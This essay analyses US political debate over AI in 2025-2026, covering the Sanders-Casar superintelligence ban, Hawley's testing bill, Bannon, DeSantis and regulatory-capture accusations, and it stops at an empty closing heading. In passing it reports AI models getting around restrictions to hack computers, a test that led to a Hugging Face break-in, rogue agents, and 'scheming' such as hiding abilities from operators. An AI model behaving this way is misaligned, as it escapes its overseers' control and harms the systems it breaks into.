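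The clause on warning signs is much more likely to cover current models. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves stated in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of warning signs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers a capacity to automate research at any speed.

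A lawyer for an AI company could reply that this reading makes much of the bill pointless. If every frontier model is illegal because it has a warning sign, the department has nothing left to charter and there is no reason to pause advanced AI separately. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that leaves another part without effect. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. On the lawyer's narrower reading, a model would have a banned trait only if it could do something like run a research programme by itself, rather than help human researchers write code.

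This reply saves the charters but makes the bans start later. If current models are covered, AI companies would have to withdraw their leading products or remove the listed abilities. Anyone who had downloaded such a model could also be breaking the law, because the bill bans possession too. If current models are not covered, companies could keep selling them, and the immediate effect would come from the pause. But then a developer would often learn only from tests after training that it had already built an illegal model. A list of early warning signs is a sensible response to that problem, but each sign also describes something ordinary. Useful coding assistants speed up AI research, and any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

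After the midterms, Casar proposed a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support. Such a bill would not have to compare machines with people, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the September bill mentions the term once without defining it. A law might allow AI to write code for AI researchers, as it already does, but ban systems that choose which experiments to run and train their successors without human approval. A company could then comply by having a person approve decisions that nobody had time to examine.

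The everyday meaning of "superintelligence" was also getting looser. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". By the end of that month NIST, the federal standards agency, had titled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. Courts would follow the bill's definition, but voters who hear "ban superintelligence" may now think of ordinary AI products, such as the assistant on their phone.

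### How Sanders argues for the ban

On 1 December Sanders gave a Senate speech in which he called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He quoted researchers and chief executives at length, including some he called godfathers of the industry. He admitted he was "not an expert" and said it was time for Congress to listen to people who were, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

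The admission strengthens Sanders's argument in one way, because opponents cannot easily dismiss a warning from the people building the technology as the fantasy of an 85-year-old socialist. But Sanders still has to choose which experts to quote, and Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, is an expert too. Since Sanders cannot judge the technical dispute himself, he needs some other reason to prefer one side.

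Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might develop safely for everyone's benefit, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This is a better argument than an appeal to authority alone because it does not require extinction to be likely. Someone who put the risk at 2% could accept a pause if it greatly reduced that risk and did little harm. But a pause that delayed a cancer treatment by three years would lead to deaths too, and one that let a more reckless developer get ahead might not make anyone safer.

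A September statement from Sanders's office also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. It said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to their word. This effectively answers the complaint that a pause is extreme, since the companies had accepted the principle. But the promises were conditional, and Sanders's office did not identify any model that had crossed a company's threshold. The bill would also go further than the promises, since none of the companies had promised to give up superintelligence permanently. Executives may also have commercial reasons to describe their products as dangerously powerful, an objection that has become a separate debate.

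In the speech, Sanders said that the government would investigate the manufacturer if a toy killed or injured children, and that the state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. Casar had earlier said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". These comparisons make the lack of federal rules sound absurd, and listeners can follow them without technical knowledge.

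These comparisons support some parts of the bill better than others. In Sanders's examples, the toy and the restaurant had already hurt people, while the bill would ban models for harm they might do. Also, when a restaurant poisons its customers, officials close only that restaurant. Casar's food truck is a closer match because its owner usually needs a permit before serving anyone. That example supports charters and approval before deployment, but not a permanent ban, since cities license food trucks so that they can operate safely.

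The comparisons with nuclear technology fit the ban better, although Sanders used them for two different purposes. In a call with reporters on 23 September, he said he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Chernobyl was an accident at a power plant, and most countries with nuclear power responded to it with stricter safety rules. The bill, with its prison terms, treats superintelligence more like a nuclear weapon, which private companies may not build however careful they are. Sanders needs the weapon comparison to justify a ban, and it holds only if superintelligence would be dangerous no matter who built it.

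Water and household bills had almost disappeared from the argument. The September statement does not mention them or jobs, and its only trace of Sanders's older case against concentrated wealth is his repeated reference to "oligarchs". In December he listed jobs among his concerns, with privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, but only as a lead-up to his greater fear for the future of humanity. Giella's account of the speech treats water and electricity as services that might fail, along with banks and hospitals, rather than as resources that data centers use up. This concern followed a series of outages in November that raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

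The local complaints still gave Sanders evidence of public support. He said that midterm votes to restrict data centers had sent "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes clearly showed opposition to data centers, but someone who voted against one because of its noise or water use may have no view on superintelligence. They are therefore weaker evidence of support for this bill than for the one he introduced in March.

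### Supporters and critics

Some current employees of AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports quite different reasons from two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but did not speak for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Scholz supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", while the bill's ban would be permanent.

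Their support is more significant than an executive's general warning because they backed a specific bill that could shut down their employers. But it does not show how common their view is among the companies' thousands of employees.

Some conservatives also want limits on superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI in mid-September with Republicans including Steve Bannon. Appearing at the same event is a much smaller commitment than supporting the bill, which would create a cabinet department and was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

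The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, would not endorse the bill either. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to end the race to build more powerful AI.

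Reason's objections are mainly about liberty. A law that punishes what a system could do, uses terms that are hard to apply, and imposes prison for recklessness gives prosecutors wide discretion. Sanders could answer that waiting for actual harm makes no sense if the harm might be irreversible. That answers the objection to banning a system for what it could do, but it does not justify unclear wording. People who could go to prison under the law need to know what it prohibits, and clearer terms would also make the ban easier to enforce.

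### Whether China would continue

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would carry on. Trump gave this reasoning in September when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He had also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some people in the industry told Casar that they opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

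How much force the objection has depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

| Who stops | If its developer can control it | If nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | The winner gains a large advantage over the other | Whichever country finishes first causes a disaster |
| Only the United States | China gains the advantage | China may still cause the disaster, though perhaps later |
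| Both countries | Neither gains the advantage | Both avoid the disaster |

Trump assumes that the winner of the race would control what it built, which would make stopping alone the worst option for the United States. Sanders assumes that nobody would control it, so winning would bring no benefit. Even then, an American ban would only delay superintelligence unless China stopped too. Sanders's case therefore depends on an agreement with China as much as his critics' case does, and the remaining dispute is whether the United States should stop before reaching one.

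The American lead that Trump boasted about would make a short pause less risky. If Chinese developers were a year behind and did not speed up, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead. A permanent ban would eventually erase any lead. American researchers could also move to countries that still allowed the work, and take their knowledge with them.

The bill would direct the government to pursue agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban, during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. Casar replied to the industry's objection by saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". His reply addresses companies that want to regulate themselves, but not people who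 accept regulation and worry that Chinese companies will escape it.

A better reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons in 1972, when they deeply distrusted each other. Each side used satellites to monitor the other, and from 1988 each also sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. Rivals can therefore make a deal without trusting each other if both fear the same disaster and each can check that the other is complying.

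That history supports an agreement better than it supports stopping alone. The United States kept its nuclear weapons while it negotiated, and most of the treaties limited arsenals without abolishing them. Compliance would also be harder to verify with AI. Satellites can find large data centers, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of how companies used them. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, seemed to have this in mind when he called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

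The research organisation RAND has also recommended that the United States invest now in technology for checking possible agreements. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper, in which RAND advises the government to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage over rivals, so it does not share Sanders's wish to stop. But the technology it recommends would make his ban more practical, since each country could confirm that the other had stopped.

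The evidence on China's intentions was mixed in late 2026. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese company Zhipu, meanwhile, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what Casar hoped to ban.

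Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump, who had begun to worry that superintelligence "may be too super", said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record added little detail. Neither government had promised to pause anything, but both had accepted AI as a subject for negotiation. That makes it harder to argue that talks with China are pointless, though it leaves open whether the United States should stop first.

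## Republicans who warn about AI

Most Republican leaders treated competition with China as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most prominent exception in Congress. He had called corporate control of AI a "true nightmare" in 2023, and on 4 September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" and could put millions of Americans out of work. Outside Congress, Steve Bannon attacked AI companies on his podcast, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida defended his state's right to regulate them.

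### Hawley on work, faith and the common man

Hawley began with the epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king searches for a plant that restores youth. He thought the leaders of AI companies were on the same quest. He accused them of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He said it had no place for farmers, factory workers and builders, who live by physical labour. He closed with a religious argument, saying that because there is only one God, "we allow no man or class of men ...".

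Some of Hawley's claims about jobs went further than Sanders's. Hawley said that self-driving vehicles would put all 3.5 million American truckers out of work "near instantly". Sanders's staff later estimated that 47% of heavy truck drivers would lose their jobs over ten years. Hawley gave no evidence that the job losses would happen so quickly, and even if driverless trucks worked perfectly, freight companies would need years to replace the trucks they own.

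He made four sets of proposals:

- Reserve most jobs for people. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments.
- Give people property rights in their data, and let them sue companies that train AI on it without permission.
- Make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, have the government inspect frontier AI systems, and set strict rules for chatbots that talk to children.
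- Leave the states free to pass their own AI laws while Congress makes up its mind.

Hawley mentioned superintelligence only as one of the things the technologists were racing towards. He warned about the people who would own the machines, not about machines escaping human control.

*Faster, Please!*, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, called the speech "thoroughly Down Wing", meaning hostile to progress, and objected that Hawley had reduced AI to a plot by Silicon Valley elites. This is a fair criticism, since a freight company can buy driverless trucks to save on wages without holding any view on transhumanism. Hawley had tried to answer it in advance by saying that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But if their beliefs make no difference, his warning about jobs does not need the part about transhumanism.

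Hawley, like Sanders, had an older cause. In a speech to the same conference six years earlier, he had complained about the divide between cosmopolitan elites and the rest of the country (Hawley, 2019, *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*). But he had to argue against his own party's president, which Sanders did not. On the day of Hawley's 2025 speech, Trump hosted technology executives and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Hawley had just begun to investigate, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Hawley had some support on the right. In 2026 he spoke about AI again at a gala for about 500 people held by American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to JD Vance.

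### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley's bill was more concerned with loss of control than his speech had been. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. That department already runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers and staff who can do classified work. The programme would work like this:

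1. Any company that builds a covered system, or starts training one, has to take part.
2. If the department asks, the company hands over the system's code, its training data and its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves).
3. Testers try to get past the system's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers. They estimate how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".
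4. The company receives a formal report on the risks.
5. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it then updates every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Hawley's definition of an adverse incident covers loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, and "scheming", such as a system hiding its abilities from its operators. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market. Laboratory tests can check whether a model deceives its testers, but they cannot show how many people employers will lay off, because that also depends on prices, laws and what customers will accept.

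Hawley's bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Legisletter's summary of the text, *DOE gets sweeping AI testing power*. That is ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to Sanders's pause but not to Hawley's tests.

Nobody could release a covered system without joining the programme and giving the department what it asked for. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion a year OpenAI was earning in late November 2026. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more.

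The tests have no pass mark. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test, because the bill does not let the department block it. The ban on release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and neither does the approval rule in Sanders's data center bill. The ban would therefore not have stopped the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

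Hawley's bill, S. 2938, would slow the industry very little by itself, but it would give Congress evidence on which to base a stricter law, such as a licensing system. Legisletter reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to evade control. These terms are vague, but that is less of a problem than in Sanders's ban, under which someone could go to prison based on a similar phrase. Officials would use Hawley's definition to decide what to study.

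### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill then sat in the Senate Commerce Committee for a year. In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk, and the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. Hawley and Blumenthal responded by asking congressional leaders for a vote on the existing bill, S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

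Solender mentions no other signatories. Legisletter lists only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee. The description fits only Marsha Blackburn, since Tennessee's other senator is not on the committee.

Hawley presented the bill as a modest step. He said the Trump administration was already testing some models informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not expect any AI proposal to reach a vote. Rick Scott of Florida listed Congress's unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found the same expectation in both parties.

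Hawley's bill, S. 2938, got no vote before the midterms. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's chairman, was negotiating a different AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that both senators said those talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election. At the start of October, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support Hawley's bill.

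Other senators tried a faster route, in which the Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects.

| Sponsor | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| John Kennedy, Republican of Louisiana | Developers must build in an emergency shutdown | The Senate blocked his attempt to speed it up, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee | People can sue over AI deepfakes | Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) |
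| Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia | AI safety | A Republican objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* |

Some of the resistance to Republican AI bills came from other Republicans. The bills' failures do not show that a majority opposed them, because one senator could block them.

Hawley also tried to make companies liable for the damage their agents do. On 30 September he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the next day that Hawley had introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would extend the federal law against hacking. Someone who recklessly deployed an agent that broke into a computer could face criminal charges and lawsuits. So could a developer that knew, or should have known,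 that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives might go to jail, according to the Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

One of the witnesses, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, said existing law might not be enough because prosecutors often have to prove that a hacker intended to do harm, and when an agent breaks in by itself there may be no person who intended it. Ohm wanted strict liability, which would make a developer pay for damage however careful it had been. Hawley's bill does not go that far. Under either rule, companies that expected to pay for damage would have a reason to test their agents for longer. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are poor protection against a disaster that leaves no one alive to bring them.

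The hearing also showed how isolated Hawley was. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to compete with China, though Ernst acknowledged people's fears. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and how companies should report incidents.

### Steve Bannon and the Pro-Human Assembly

Bannon holds no office, but his podcast reaches many of Trump's supporters. He was warning about AI before the alarm of 2026. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quoted him that June calling a group of AI leaders, including Musk, Altman and Amodei, "the four horsemen of the apocalypse".

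In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans and kept the guest list secret. The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the blog post *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (Intelligibberish, 2026). Steve Bannon supported the declaration, as did the AFL-CIO and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

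The Future of Life Institute, which had published the declaration's principles, then organised the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on 15 September. Sanders and Bannon both spoke there. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the audience and speakers included clergy, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

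Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who spoke after him, said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", using Sanders's favourite word for the owners of AI companies. They disagreed about China. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home: "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

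In April, Sanders had already shown what he meant by cooperation when he held a panel at the Capitol. American researchers there discussed existential risk with scientists who joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). A full quarantine would probably rule out such meetings.

Sanders's and Bannon's policies on chips are closer than their speeches suggest. Sanders's data center bill would also stop chip sales to China until China passed laws like the American ones. Someone who wanted a treaty could support Bannon's export ban to pressure Beijing. But the pressure would work only if the United States offered to lift the ban in return for a deal, which Bannon did not propose.

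### Ron DeSantis and the power of the states

In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Hawley was among those who fought the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In his September speech he said that Congress "can't kneecap our state governments from moving first", and accused fellow conservatives of abandoning federalism for the sake of large technology companies.

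Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, which brought him into conflict with Governor DeSantis of Florida. In early December DeSantis proposed state AI rules that would give parents more control over children's use of chatbots, restrict insurers that use AI to deny claims, and let local governments refuse large data centers. A week later Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

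DeSantis argued that an executive order cannot override a state law and that only Congress can. He was right about the order. The president can use one to direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but the law stays in force unless a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it. A threat to cut funding can still persuade a legislature to drop a bill.

Trump and DeSantis disagreed more about who should set AI policy than about the policy itself. In his order, Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules but spare those on child safety and most of those on data centers, which were a large part of DeSantis's plan. DeSantis was mainly trying to regulate products people already used, and his December proposals would not have limited the training of more powerful models.

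He may have had an electoral reason to keep his distance from the White House. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists both him and Vance among the leading potential candidates for president in 2028.

The dispute over state powers continued in 2026 and created a dilemma for Republicans who wanted stronger rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the federal government block dangerous models but would also override state AI laws. Those who cared most about superintelligence might accept that trade, because a state has little control over what a company trains elsewhere, but those more concerned about children or data centers could lose more than they gained.

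In a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, groups on the left and right asked for binding federal standards and for states to be free to go further. The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

### How their case differs from Sanders's

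Hawley and Sanders both blame a small group of rich men. Hawley said AI strengthens people "who are already the most powerful in the world". In April 2026, Sanders said the richest and most powerful people were "building a runaway train with no brakes". They disagree about what is wrong with this, and therefore about how to fix it.

| Subject | Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis | Sanders |
|---|---|---|
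| Work | A calling from God that lets a man support a family (Hawley) | A source of income that owners are taking from workers |
| Family | Age checks and parental control over chatbots (Hawley and DeSantis) | Children who turn to AI for emotional support |
| Use of people's writing and art | Each person owns their data and can sue (Hawley) | The public owns half of each large AI company |
| China | Cut it off from American technology (Bannon) | Negotiate a treaty |
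| Who makes the rules | States should be free to act before Congress does (Hawley and DeSantis) | A federal department for AI, with local approval of data centers |
| Climate | Absent from Hawley's speech | No end to the construction halt until new data centers stop making climate change worse |

The row on writing and art shows how the two parties differ. Hawley and Sanders both think AI companies took people's work without paying for it. Hawley treats this as theft from individuals, and in July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill on data rights and pirated works, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). Under that approach, a novelist could sue, but someone who had written only a few online reviews would get little. Sanders treats the same work as a common resource, so his wealth fund would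 pay the novelist and the reviewer the same amount.

Hawley and Sanders also disagree about whether money can make up for lost work. If driverless trucks were perfectly safe and every former driver received a share of the profits equal to their old wage, that would meet much of Sanders's complaint about who gains from automation. Hawley would still object, because he thinks a good job is "the heart" of a good life and that only humans should drive trucks.

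Hawley's case relies more on faith and family than Sanders's does, but the two overlap on children. His office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025) reports his view that protecting children "should be our lodestar". He and Blumenthal also introduced the GUARD Act to protect children from chatbots, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Parents can support such a bill without having a view on God, class or superintelligence.

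### How far the alliance goes

There is a small cross-party alliance on AI. Hawley has written AI bills with Blumenthal and Murphy, and in November 2025 he and Warner introduced one that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Sanders had called for the same requirement in his jobs report a month earlier. After the midterms, Hawley also called for a national moratorium on data centers, which Sanders had wanted for almost a year.

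Sanders remained the only Senate sponsor of his moratorium bill. He and Hawley can work together, as they did in February 2025 when they introduced a bill to cap credit card interest at 10%. The more likely obstacle is that Sanders's bill would keep construction frozen until Congress had also passed laws on climate change, union labour and sharing AI companies' wealth. Hawley would find it easier to cosponsor a shorter bill that halted construction until households no longer paid for data centers' power.

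Public ownership is probably the hardest remedy for the two sides to agree on. Sanders strongly supports it and discussed it privately with Sam Altman, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*. Hawley's bill, S. 2938, includes "potential nationalization" among the options that the Energy Department should study if superintelligence seems likely. But the bill treats a government takeover as an emergency measure against a dangerous technology, while Sanders wants the public to own AI companies even if their technology is safe.

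Taxes and union rules also divide the parties, though less neatly. Hawley preferred to bar machines from certain jobs, which would protect a truck driver more directly than a robot tax would. His speech did not propose such a tax, a shorter working week or seats for workers on company boards. On unions he is closer to Sanders than most Republicans are, and in 2025 he introduced a bill to help newly organised workers get a first contract sooner. An AI bill with strong union provisions might therefore keep Hawley's support but lose the votes of other Republicans it needed.

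Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, so a bill supported by every Democrat and independent still needed 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. S. 2938, which would require companies only to submit to tests, had two Republican backers, Hawley and Blackburn.

The alliance has been more effective at stopping bills. The 99 to 1 vote against the ten-year ban on state AI laws overstates the agreement, since many senators joined only once the ban was clearly going to fail. But opponents of such a ban do not have to agree on what the states should do. DeSantis can defend Florida's chatbot rules and a progressive can defend California's rules on AI companies, and both will oppose the same federal bill.

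## The charge that warnings about AI are a tactic

Many opponents of AI rules questioned the motives of the people asking for them. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt its rivals. Other critics thought politicians were using the danger as a pretext for policies they already wanted. On the left, some researchers argued that talk of extinction advertises AI products and distracts from the harm AI does now.

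### Sacks, Anthropic and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he also wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

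Regulatory capture means companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. A large company can do this by supporting rules that cost every company about the same amount, because a fixed cost burdens small companies more. An example would be a law that made each AI developer spend $10 million a year on safety tests, audits and lawyers.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt |
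|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

If the smallest developer had been making $7.5 million in profit, the law without an exemption would leave it with a $2.5 million loss. The largest might gain, because it could pick up customers when small rivals closed. With the exemption, the smallest developer has a slight advantage, and the middle one has the most reason to complain.

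Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed it about two weeks before Sacks's post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks a week after the post in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He began by agreeing with JD Vance that AI should help people, for example in medicine. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups, since many of them were its customers.

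The federal bills mostly set their thresholds by computing power instead of revenue. Josh Hawley's testing bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a company would have to spend about $139 million on a single training run to reach that threshold:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

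Few startups could afford that, and $10 million in compliance costs would raise the total by only about 7%. The main obstacle for a new frontier developer is the price of computing, which would remain even if Congress passed no law.

The pause in Sanders's superintelligence bill starts at a tenth of that computing power, which costs about $14 million, an amount a well-funded startup could pay. If companies could keep selling models they had already trained, the pause would protect them from newcomers while it lasted. This bill therefore fits Sacks's description best, but it would also threaten Anthropic with forced dissolution.

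The charge has more force against Anthropic's proposals on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on Chinese rivals. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. He argued that Chinese companies used distillation to copy the abilities of American models. If the crackdown worked, Anthropic would also face fewer cheap competitors. The safety argument could still be right, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but the company has a commercial reason to favour the rule even with an exemption for small developers.

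The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker had heard this only second hand, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei then wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead.

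Delay supports Sacks's argument better than compliance costs do. A startup with enough cash for a year would lose a quarter of that time if it had to wait three months for approval, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models. Here too, a size threshold would exempt the startup unless its model was one of the most capable.

Kahn compared AI with restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it applies less well to frontier AI, which a handful of companies already dominate, so losing even one competitor would matter more.

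### Vance's "Trojan horse"

On 14 September 2026 Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any company or say what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

He had held this view long before the alarm of September 2026, so he did not invent it in response. In Paris in February 2025, he said that established companies were often the ones demanding the strictest regulation, and that governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or those companies. Stokel-Walker describes him as worried that large companies will use heavy rules to shut out smaller ones.

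Vance also accepted that AI had risks, and said he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules so that the rules would last. His suspicion is a good reason to read a bill closely, especially for who pays and who is exempt, but a poor reason to reject it, since a company can ask for a sensible rule for selfish reasons. The same suspicion should apply to companies that ask for no rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that the AI industry had donated heavily to elect Donald Trump because he promised to leave it alone.

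By June 2026 some of those executives had changed their minds and wanted formal rules, because they could at least plan around them. The government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, and executives told reporters that this improvised system was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Their change of mind had little to do with either startups or extinction.

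### The executives' calls for a slowdown

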